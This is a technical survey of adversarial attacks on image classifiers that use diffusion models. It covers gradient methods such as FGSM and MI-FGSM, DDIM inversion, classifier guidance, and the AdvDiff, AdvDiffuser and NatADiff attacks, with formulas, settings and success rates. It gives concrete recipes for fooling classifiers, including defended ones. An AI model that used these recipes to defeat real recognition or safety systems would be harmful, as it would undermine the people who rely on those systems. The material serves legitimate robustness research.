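# Diffusion-model-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers and retrieval systems

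## Adversarial examples and diffusion models: the basics

An adversarial attack on an image model alters or generates an image so that the model produces a wrong output while people still see the original content. The resulting image is an adversarial example, and the model under attack is the target model. The target may be a classifier, which assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, or a retrieval system, which searches a database for pictures like the one submitted. Through the 2010s, attackers mostly added faint noise to the pixels of a photograph. Since 2023, many have instead used diffusion models, which are the neural networks behind most image generators and produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps.

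Adversarial examples predate diffusion models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts earlier experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which some adversarial examples were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. Networks with quite different architectures often misclassified the same altered image, so an attacker may succeed without access to the target model.

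### Objectives and access

Let f be a classifier, x a photograph that f labels correctly as y, and x′ the altered version. The loss J(x′, y) is a number that grows as f gives the label y a lower probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. An untargeted attack wants any wrong answer, f(x′) ≠ y, and so solves

maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

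The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. A targeted attack wants one chosen wrong label y\*, so that f(x′) = y\*, and solves

minimise J(x′, y\*) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Targeted attacks are more demanding than untargeted ones. ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, and in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another uninteresting. They therefore also steered images towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They kept ε at or below 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 remain common.

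The objective can also be to find the smallest distance d(x, x′) at which f outputs the chosen label. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this hard problem and relaxes it into a weighted sum of distance and loss. Here d need not measure pixel differences, so a diffusion attack can change many pixels by a lot, provided the picture stays natural and keeps its meaning.

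The attacker's method for solving either problem depends on their access to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker can't do this and must use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model that they can fully inspect, then submits it to the target model. In a query attack, the attacker sends trial images to the target model and adjusts them based on its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs for the labels, and decision-based attacks, which use only the winning label.

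Transfer attacks need no contact with the target model beforehand, so its owner has no trial images to notice. Their success depends on how similar the surrogate model is to the target. Query attacks avoid this dependence, but classical ones in pixel space can need thousands of queries per image.

### Gradient-based attacks and overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

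x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by the full budget in that direction. With a budget of 16/255, a pixel with value 120 can be changed to anything from 104 to 136. FGSM changes it to 136 if the gradient there is positive and to 104 if it is negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the n weights have average size m and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by ε · m · n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With an average weight size of 0.001 and ε = 16/255, the output grows by about 9.4, though each input value changes by only about 6% of its range. Deep networks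 are not linear, but they argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same accumulation to occur.

A single long step assumes that the gradient keeps its direction all the way, which it often does not. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated FGSM with a small step α:

x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₖ, y)))

The "clip" function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. This iterated version, usually called I-FGSM, recomputes the gradient at each step. It almost always fools the network used to compute the gradient.

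It does worse on other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain this as overfitting: the iteration greedily follows the surrogate's gradient into a poor local maximum, a high point of the loss that belongs to this one set of weights and that other models need not share. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, carries a running memory g of earlier gradients:

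gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(x′ₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x′ₖ, y)‖₁

x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next round, and setting μ = 0 reduces the method to I-FGSM. Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of absolute values over all pixels, puts the gradients from different rounds on the same scale. A targeted attack replaces y with y\* and changes the plus sign before α to a minus.

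A common setting divides the budget of 16/255 into ten steps of 1.6/255. Suppose a pixel has value 120 and its normalised gradient is +4 × 10⁻⁶ in the first round and −1 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. I-FGSM moves the pixel to 121.6 and then back to 120. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 adds the second gradient to the first, so g goes from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Because g is still positive, the pixel continues to 123.2 despite the negative gradient in the second round.

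In 2017, Dong and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and fooled the unseen Inception-v4 with 28.2% of FGSM images, 22.8% of I-FGSM images and 48.8% of MI-FGSM images. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 when they reran all three attacks with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate and ε = 16/255. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each model misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer, whose design differs sharply from the surrogate's, and the last column averages the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50.

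| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean of seven unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 34.3 |

Iterating the attack doubles its success rate on the surrogate model but cuts it by almost a third on other models, as expected if the attack overfits to the surrogate. Adding momentum (MI-FGSM) raises success on other models above the single-step rate, yet about two thirds of the images still fail to fool an unseen model. Newer gradient-based attacks transfer considerably better, so MI-FGSM is a weak baseline for judging other attacks.

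### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. Most later work builds on the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. Start from a clean image x₀ and add a little Gaussian noise, of variance βₜ, at each of 1,000 steps. There is no need to run the steps one by one, because a single formula leads directly to step t:

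xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ, the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t, falls from almost 1 to almost 0. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, βₜ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The image's weight falls from 0.95 at step 100 to 0.28 at step 500, while the noise's weight rises from 0.32 to 0.96. By step 1,000, almost nothing of the image remains.

A neural network, ε_θ(xₜ, t), takes the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise z. The subscript θ stands for the network's weights; ε without a subscript still means the perturbation budget. Each training iteration draws an image, a random step and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖z − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

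Once the network can predict the noise, rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean image at any step:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

Attackers rely on this estimate because a classifier trained on ordinary photographs is unreliable on half-noisy ones. The estimate's quality varies considerably during generation. An error in the predicted noise is multiplied by about 3.4 in x̂₀ at step 500 but by only 0.34 at step 100, so the classifier's gradient is more informative towards the end of generation.

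To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. Each reverse step draws xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian with variance σₜ² and mean

μ_θ(xₜ, t) = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)), where αₜ = 1 − βₜ

The mean removes a small part of the predicted noise, and the variance adds a little new randomness. Ho and colleagues fixed the variance in advance. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows that a network that predicts the true noise has the exact reverse mean, so predicting noise is enough. As in classifier guidance, an attacker can add a term to this mean at every step to push the sample towards images that a classifier misclassifies.

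### Deterministic sampling and its inversion

A thousand random steps are slow, and they leave no way of tracing a finished image back to its starting noise. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the randomness without retraining the network. Their sampler, DDIM, first estimates the clean image and then mixes the predicted noise back in at the next lower level:

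xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

(They write α where Ho and colleagues write ᾱ.) The same starting noise now always yields the same image. The sampler can also skip most of the steps and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the original procedure.

Determinism makes it possible to run the process in the other direction. DDIM inversion starts from a real photograph and climbs towards the noise that would have generated it:

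xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ₋₁, t)

with x̂₀ now computed from xₜ₋₁ and the same noise prediction. An exact reversal would need the network's prediction at xₜ, which is the very thing the attacker is trying to find. Inversion substitutes the prediction at xₜ₋₁, on the assumption that neighbouring steps give nearly the same answer.

That assumption is weakest when the photograph is still almost free of noise. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, tested it on generated images of faces, bedrooms and churches, and found significant errors in the first inversion steps even when they used 1,000 steps. They got better results by solving the first step with gradient descent and refining each later step by repeated substitution. Their models worked on pixels and did not use text, so the size of the error may differ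 in systems like Stable Diffusion. Still, when an attack starts by inverting a photograph, some of the visible difference probably comes from imperfect reconstruction rather than from the attack.

### Latent space and text prompts

Stable Diffusion, the open model behind many of these attacks, uses the design in Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model adds and removes noise on that grid rather than on the pixels, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The encoder shrinks height and width by a factor f, so with f = 8 a 224 × 224 photograph becomes a 28 × 28 grid with a few numbers in each cell. A partly noised grid of this kind is called a diffusion latent, and all the formulas above apply to it unchanged.

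Rombach and colleagues used compression to save computation, but it also matters to attackers. The encoder discards much of the fine detail that people barely perceive, and FGSM makes its changes in that kind of detail. When an attacker changes the latent, the decoder tends to produce altered texture, colour or shape. These alterations can be large in pixel terms and still look like part of the scene.

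Text-guided diffusion models take in the prompt through cross-attention, a layer that compares every position in the latent with every word of the prompt and adds information from the words that match best. This comparison produces a map of which regions correspond to which word, and some attacks manipulate that map.

Prompts alone often have a weak effect, so samplers exaggerate it by classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler uses

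ε̃ = ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅) + w · (ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅))

With w = 0 the prompt has no influence, with w = 1 the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and a larger w moves the result further in the same direction. If the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, w = 2.5 gives 0.20. Unlike classifier guidance, the method needs no separate classifier. In an attack, the prompt usually names what the photograph shows, which keeps the image close to its original content while other terms move the target model's output away from that content.

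### From GANs to diffusion models

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) formally defined adversarial examples without a pixel budget before diffusion attacks appeared. If o(x) is the label people would give a realistic image x, and f(x) is the classifier's label, then x is an unrestricted adversarial example whenever f(x) ≠ o(x), whether or not it resembles an existing photograph. Adversarial examples made within a pixel budget are a subset of these. A stop sign generated from scratch, with a different size or typeface, also qualifies if drivers still recognise it but the classifier mislabels it.

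Their attack used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into images by competing against a second network trained to detect fakes. ("Adversarial" here refers to that competition, not to attacks.) They searched for generator inputs that produced images the target model mislabelled. Additional loss terms kept the input near a random starting point, for variety, and penalised images that an auxiliary classifier did not assign to the intended class. There was no original photograph to establish the true label, so five crowd workers voted on each image.

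The team attacked two defences on handwritten digits, both with a mathematical guarantee for budgets up to 0.1 of the pixel range. The guarantees cap the success rate of any attack within that budget at 35.0% and 5.8%, while the unrestricted attack reached 86.6% and 88.8%. These results are consistent with the guarantees, which cover only images within the budget, but an attacker has no reason to stay within it. The team tested only digits and faces sorted by gender, partly because workers could label them unambiguously.

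GANs were a poor basis for further work. Rombach and colleagues report that GANs' good results are mostly confined to data of limited variety. Training is unstable, and a GAN can collapse into producing only a few kinds of image. Diffusion models train on a simple prediction error and cover varied scenes much better. Pretrained diffusion models are freely available, accept text prompts, and can start from a given photograph through DDIM inversion. GANs remained faster, however. The DDIM paper by Song and colleagues reports that, on 2020 hardware, generating 50,000 tiny images took under a minute with a GAN and about 20 hours with the original diffusion sampler.

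*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the attack DiffAttack, makes two further arguments. First, a text-to-image model has learned to connect words with objects, so it may serve as an extra surrogate alongside the classifier. Second, some defences clean images by running them through a diffusion model, and an adversarial example that still works after denoising may also work after being denoised again. Both are hypotheses about transfer and robustness that need testing. According to the query-attack paper by Chen and colleagues, diffusion models have become the main prior for unrestricted adversarial examples, meaning the main model of what a natural image looks like.

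### Reading the scores

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the tested model gets wrong:

attack success rate = (number of x′ with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of all x′)

For a targeted attack, the numerator of the success rate counts only the images that receive the chosen label y\*. Residual accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, so in the untargeted case the two measures add up to 100% on the same images. Papers use both, and a stronger attack has a higher success rate but a lower residual accuracy. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues reports success rates, where 40% is a middling result. The DiffAttack paper reports accuracy, where 40% means that the attack fooled the model on 60% of the images.

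Converting between accuracy and attack success rate does not make two papers' results comparable, because classifiers also make errors on unmodified photographs. In the DiffAttack tests, eleven classifiers averaged 89.4% accuracy on the clean images, so by the formula above, an attack that changes nothing would have a success rate of 10.6%. For Inception-v3 alone, it would be 19.5%.

Two further scores concern appearance. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both through an Inception network, summarises each set's internal features by their mean m and covariance C, and computes

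FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means more alike, but zero is seldom the right point of reference. Chen and colleagues compared 1,000 images with the ImageNet validation set, and the unaltered originals already scored 57.8. A DiffAttack score of 62.6 on that scale is about 5 points worse than no attack at all. FID also says nothing about individual pictures. An attack that replaced every dog with a convincing cat, and every cat with a dog, could score very well.

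LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares each altered image with its original. It feeds both through a pretrained network and adds up weighted differences between their features at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher values mean a larger perceived difference. Because LPIPS needs an original, it cannot be used for adversarial examples that a model generates from scratch.

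## Steering each denoising step with the classifier's gradient

Each reverse step of a diffusion model draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian, and the most direct diffusion attacks move that Gaussian's mean. They adapt classifier guidance, an image-generation method that needs few changes to become an attack. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used this method, which relies on a classifier's gradients, to make better but somewhat less varied pictures of a chosen class.

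### Classifier guidance

Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the ordinary reverse step. To get an image of class y, the sampler should draw xₜ₋₁ from a distribution that also takes y into account. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is a product (∝ means "equal up to a constant factor"):

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y) ∝ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · p(y | xₜ₋₁)

The first factor is the Gaussian and the second is the classifier's probability for y. Because the classifier is a deep network, the product has no simple formula. A single step changes the image very little, however, so a straight-line approximation around μ is good enough:

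log p(y | x) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (x − μ) · g, where g = ∇ₓ log p(y | x) at x = μ

Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

−(x − μ)²/2σ² + (x − μ) · g = −(x − μ − σ²g)²/2σ² + constant

The right-hand side is the logarithm of another Gaussian, with the same variance and with mean μ + σ²g. Multiplying the step by the classifier's probability therefore shifts the mean by the variance times the gradient. A guidance scale s multiplies this shift, so the new mean is μ + sσ²g.

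If a pixel has mean 0.30, variance 0.04 and gradient 2, guidance at scale 1 moves the mean to 0.30 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.38. The step's standard deviation is 0.2, so this shift is well within the randomness the sampler adds. It matters because it recurs in roughly the same direction over many steps. At scale 10 the mean becomes 1.10, four standard deviations from the diffusion model's original mean.

DDIM sampling has no variance to multiply by, so guidance enters through the noise prediction instead:

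ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

This works because the predicted noise, divided by −√(1 − ᾱₜ), estimates the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Adding the classifier's gradient to that estimate gives the gradient for noisy images of class y.

The derivation does not require a classifier. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes GLIDE, a later system that shifts the same mean using the gradient of a similarity score between the image and caption. Attacks on retrieval systems can likewise use a score computed from hash codes.

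### From guidance to attack

In an attack, the diffusion model generates an image of the true class y while the gradient comes from the target model and points towards a wrong class y\*. Ordinary classifier guidance relies on a classifier trained on noisy images (*Generative Models*, 2026), whereas an off-the-shelf target model has had no such training.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, note that guidance from an ordinary classifier typically produces a coherent picture that does not show the requested class, although the classifier assigns it to that class. An attacker wants this result, though it is a defect for image generation. They suggest that it is a compromise between the diffusion model, which keeps the image close to natural photographs, and the classifier's gradient, which moves the image toward the nearest region that the classifier labels y\*. Such regions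 often lie imperceptibly close to natural images, so the sampler ends up adding a hidden perturbation. Training the classifier on noisy images removes many of these regions, which forces the gradient to change what the picture shows.

### Adversarial examples as samples from a product

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, arrived at the same shifted mean from the definition of an attack. They treat an adversarial example as a random sample from a product of two distributions:

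p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x | y\*) · p_dis(x | x_orig)

The victim distribution p_vic ("victim" is their word for the target model) favours images that the model labels y\*, and the distance distribution p_dis favours images close to the original photograph. They set p_vic ∝ exp(−c₂ · J(x, y\*)) and p_dis ∝ exp(−c₁ · d(x_orig, x)), where J is the loss and d the distance. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

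p_adv(x) ∝ exp(−[c₁ · d(x_orig, x) + c₂ · J(x, y\*)])

The bracket contains the weighted sum of distance and loss that conventional attacks minimise. If both weights are 1, an image at distance 1 with loss 3 has a total of 4, and one at distance 2 with loss 0.5 has a total of 2.5. The second image is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable, because its loss is 2.5 lower and its distance is only 1 greater. Zhang and colleagues proved that Langevin sampling, gradient descent with noise added at each step, draws from this distribution when run on the conventional objective.

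This view is useful because p_dis need not come from a distance formula. If d is the squared difference between pixels, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the photograph, and it penalises a shifted object as severely as a ruined one. Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a diffusion model fine-tuned on that one photograph. The model's samples vary while keeping the content recognisable. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), which builds on their work, points out that any distribution centred on the original would work, and that choosing one implicitly defines a distance.

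To sample from the product, they divide the victim distribution evenly among the T denoising steps. Each step multiplies the diffusion model's Gaussian by p_vic(x̂₀ | y\*) raised to the power 1/T, where x̂₀ is the current estimate of the clean image. The approximation used for classifier guidance then gives a Gaussian with mean

μ + (c/T) · σ² · g, where g = −∇J(x̂₀, y\*)

If the loss J is cross-entropy, −J is the log-probability of y\*. Then g is the classifier-guidance gradient taken through the clean estimate, and c/T is the guidance scale. With T = 1,000 and c = 1,000, the pixel in the earlier example again moves from 0.30 to 0.38.

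Under this account, the attacks also differ in which images p_dis covers. An attack alters an existing photograph if p_dis covers images near that photograph, and generates a new image if p_dis covers all images of a class, as in AdvDiff.

### AdvDiff: guiding the steps and the starting noise

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, attack with a pretrained class-conditional diffusion model and need no retraining. Their algorithm runs as follows:

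1. Draw random starting noise x_T.
2. Take an ordinary reverse step, with classifier-free guidance towards the true class y, to get xₜ₋₁.
3. Feed xₜ₋₁ to the target model and add s · σₜ² · ∇ log p(y\* | xₜ₋₁) to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image is finished.
4. Keep the finished image x₀ if the target model labels it y\*.
5. Add a · σ̄_T² · ∇ log p(y\* | x₀) to the starting noise, where a is a second scale and σ̄_T² is the variance of the fully noised image. Return to step 2, for N rounds in total.

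Step 3 applies the mean shift derived above, but computes the gradient at the sampled image instead of at the mean. The two are close enough that this makes little difference. Dai and colleagues found the guidance ineffective early in generation, when the image is still very noisy.

Step 5 carries information from the finished image back to the initial noise, but its justification is weaker. Dai and colleagues again use a straight-line approximation, this time around x_T = x₀, but x_T is nearly pure noise and x₀ is a finished picture, so the two are far apart. The correction is therefore better regarded as a useful heuristic. They recommend keeping N, the number of correction rounds, small because the guidance in step 3 already gave high success rates and more rounds lowered image quality.

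The ImageNet experiments used 200 DDIM steps, N = 5, s = 0.7 and a = 0.5. When any wrong label counted as a success, AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 with 99.8% of its images and WideResNet-50-2 with 99.9%, at 9.2 seconds per image. An attack built on BigGAN, a large GAN, reached 96.8% and 96.5%. On handwritten digits, AdvDiff fooled two ordinary classifiers with 94.2% and 92.1% of its images, while standard gradient-based attacks reached 99% or more.

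The success rates are too close to show much about which attack is better, so Dai and colleagues also compared image quality, where the evidence is mixed. The diffusion model's FID rose from 12.3 without an attack to 16.2 with AdvDiff, and BigGAN's rose from 19.3 to 25.4. AdvDiff's images have the better FID, but both scores worsened by about 31%. The Inception Score favours AdvDiff much more clearly, falling by about a tenth for AdvDiff and by about half for BigGAN. However, that score is high when an Inception network labels the images confidently and with variety, so adversarial examples that also fool Inception will lower it, a problem Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, is better evidence for AdvDiff. It dropped from 0.94 to 0.90 for AdvDiff and from 0.95 to 0.81 for BigGAN.

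Large guidance scales degrade the images. At s = 10, AdvDiff produced noisy textures, and at a = 10 the whole image could become noisy. The pixel example suggests this happens because the classifier's gradient moves values too far from the diffusion model's training inputs for the model to correct them. An excessive a shifts the starting noise away from the standard Gaussian distribution the model was trained to start from. Suitable values also depend on the diffusion model. When Collins and colleagues reran the attack on Stable Diffusion, they started with a scale of 500 and raised it by 250 after each failed attempt.

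### Pushing away from the true label

Images from the targeted version of AdvDiff did not transfer well. Those made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, 20.5% of the time. Dai and colleagues then replaced the gradient towards y\* with −∇ log p(y | x), which lowers the probability of the true class without targeting a particular wrong class. The success rate against ResNet-152 rose to 52.0%.

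The paper's explanation is that models place the boundary around a particular wrong class in different places. A gradient aimed at "anole" follows the surrogate's boundary between anoles and everything else. The evidence for the true class is more similar across models, so weakening it affects many of them at once. The paper doesn't test this explanation separately, but the explanation fits the usual practice in transfer attacks of raising the loss on the true label.

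The change raised FID from 16.2 to 22.8. In the derivation, guidance towards y\* multiplies the reverse step by a probability, and the result describes images that plausibly belong to both conditions. Pushing away from y divides by a probability, and the quotient keeps growing as the classifier's confidence in y approaches zero. Pushing away from y also directly opposes the diffusion model, because classifier-free guidance adds evidence for y at the same steps. Dai and colleagues left a better design to future work.

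### AdvDiffuser: an inner attack and a protective mask

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) runs a complete gradient-based attack inside each denoising step. After the diffusion model produces xₜ₋₁, AdvDiffuser applies projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like I-FGSM but here pulls the result back into a ball around xₜ₋₁ instead of clipping each pixel. The ball's radius is a fixed fraction of the noise scheduled for that step, so the permitted change shrinks as the image becomes cleaner. PGD stops as soon as the target model misclassifies the image. The ImageNet experiments used 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD iterations in each.

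AdvDiff's shift is proportional to the gradient and fades as the target model becomes confident in y\*, whereas PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A sign step over more than 100,000 values is hundreds of units long, far longer than the radius, so the projection puts the result on the edge of the ball whatever the gradient's size. Dai and colleagues argue that such steps disrupt generation. In their tests, AdvDiffuser scored worse than AdvDiff on both FID (26.8 against 16.2) and precision (0.70 against 0.90). They used their own implementation of AdvDiffuser, so the gap may partly reflect its settings.

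AdvDiffuser can generate images from scratch, but it can also start from a photograph and protect the main object in it. A technique called Grad-CAM first marks the regions that contribute most to the target model's recognition of the true class. This gives a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and every denoising step ends with

xₜ₋₁ ← m · (original photograph, noised to level t − 1) + (1 − m) · (attacked image)

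If a pixel is 0.50 in the noised photograph and 0.70 in the attacked image, a mask value of 0.8 gives 0.54. Most of the change therefore goes into the background and other regions that matter less to the classification.

In white-box tests on ImageNet, AdvDiffuser cut the accuracy of three models trained to resist attacks to 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.6%, with an LPIPS of only 0.05. The best known attacks with a budget of 4/255 had left them at 38.1%, 34.9% and 29.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, AdvDiffuser left three robust models with between 9.8% and 11.8% accuracy. (The paper's caption labels these numbers as success rates, but the same table gives 0.27% for an undefended model, which makes sense only as residual accuracy.) With celebrity faces generated from scratch, it fooled a robust gender classifier 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an earlier GAN attack.

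### NatADiff: a prompt that names both classes

The two 2023 attacks rely on the target model's gradient to produce the error, while NatADiff, from 2025, also uses the diffusion model. Collins and colleagues started from natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Context causes many of these errors. For example, ResNet-50 mistook a school bus beside snowbanks for a snowplough, apparently because it had learned to associate vehicles near snowbanks with snowploughs. Different classifiers often learn the same shortcuts, so a picture that triggers one shortcut may fool several classifiers.

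NatADiff starts from random noise and combines three noise predictions from Stable Diffusion: one without a prompt, one for the true class, and one for a prompt of the form "toilet paper and tiger", which names the wrong class and then the true one. Let v_y be the difference that the true-class prompt makes to the prediction, and v_both the difference that the joint prompt makes. The guided prediction is

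ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅) + 7.5 · (1 − κ) · v_y + 7.5 · κ · v_both − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · g

The mixing weight κ (which Collins and colleagues write as μ) sets how far the image moves towards the overlap of the two classes. The term g is the surrogate's gradient towards the wrong class. At their setting of κ = 0.2, the true-class prompt has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt 1.5. Suppose the predictions for one latent value are 0.10 without a prompt, 0.14 for "tiger" and 0.06 for the joint prompt. Without g, the combined prediction is 0.10 + 6 × 0.04 − 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.28. With κ = 0, it would be 0.40.

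Collins and colleagues also changed how they compute g. They pass the clean estimate x̂₀ through the decoder, so the surrogate receives something like a finished picture, and average the surrogate's outputs over several transformed versions of that picture. Hidden perturbations are sensitive to cropping and rotation, so averaging weakens them and favours visible features of the wrong class. In a separate test, averaging lowered white-box success from 98.7% to 96.9% and worsened FID from 56.7 to 66.5, but improved transfer.

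During part of the generation, the sampler also adds noise back after a step and repeats the step, five times in all, so that the diffusion model can repair damage to the image. If the finished image does not fool the surrogate, the algorithm raises s and tries again, up to five attempts.

The wrong class can be chosen at random or be the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true class's name according to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Collins and colleagues tested each option on 2,000 images and reran AdvDiff in the same way. The table gives white-box success rates in percent. FID compares the generated images with the ImageNet validation set.

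| Attack and wrong class | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H | FID, attack on ResNet-50 | FID, attack on ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, random | 99.6 | 99.6 | 92.6 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| AdvDiff, similar | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 66.5 | 88.0 |
| NatADiff, similar | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 51.4 | 53.9 |

With white-box access, NatADiff has little advantage. It takes about 103 seconds per image, against 13.5 for AdvDiff, and its images are clearly worse when the target is a random wrong class. The main reason to use it is that its attacks transfer to other classifiers. The worst FID, 88.0, came from random targets on ViT-H, the largest classifier tested. Collins and colleagues found visible artefacts in those images and concluded that they inflated the success rate, since an image too damaged for anyone to classify also counts as a success.

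### Drift towards the wrong class

An image is an unrestricted adversarial example only if the classifier's label differs from the label people would give. The success rate instead compares the classifier's label with the class that the attacker told the diffusion model to draw. If guidance turns a tiger into a roll of toilet paper, the label "toilet paper" is correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

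The product-of-distributions account predicts both that this will happen and where. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the victim distribution alone, using classifiers of handwritten digits. Samples from an ordinary classifier showed only indistinct hints of digits, while those from a classifier trained to resist attacks were clearly legible. The images to which a robust model assigns the highest probability of being a "1" therefore look like a 1. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the victim distribution by a simple distance distribution and targeted the digit 1, the samples showed traces of both the original digit and the 1.

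The risk therefore depends on the target model. Many imperceptible changes can make an ordinary classifier choose a wrong label, and following the gradient produces one before the picture's content has to change. The more a classifier relies on the same features as people, the fewer such changes exist, until the only way to raise the wrong class's probability is to draw that class. The poor images from random-target attacks on ViT-H fit this pattern, though results from a single model are weak evidence.

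Collins and colleagues tested drift directly by raising κ from 0 to 0.5 with random wrong classes. Success averaged over nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and FID improved from 67.7 to 61.7. Both measures were best at the highest setting, but some images contained objects from both the true and wrong classes, and in others the wrong class had replaced the true one entirely. FID does not detect such swaps. Collins and colleagues chose κ = 0.2 partly because they saw neither problem in the images they inspected at that setting.

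They then showed 22 people 60 images each, made at κ = 0.2 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Even if the other 9% had all been counted as successful attacks, close to nine in ten images would still have fooled ResNet-50 while people saw the true class, so most of the white-box result holds.

The study has two limitations. Participants apparently gave one answer per image, since the answers add up to 100%, so a picture of a tiger next to toilet paper could pass as "tiger". A classifier that labels this picture "toilet paper" has hardly made a mistake, even though ImageNet allows only one label per picture. The study also covered only 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000, because untrained people confuse finer categories. Choosing the most similar wrong class as the target tends to pair these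 finer categories, for example two dog breeds, and few participants could tell whether the image had changed from one to the other.

NatADiff's prompt also doesn't match its rationale. The school bus photograph contains snowbanks but no snowplough, so the label "snowplough" is an error. The joint prompt, however, names the wrong object itself rather than the scenery that usually surrounds it. At a low weight, this may add only a texture or a shape, but the formula doesn't prevent the object from appearing.

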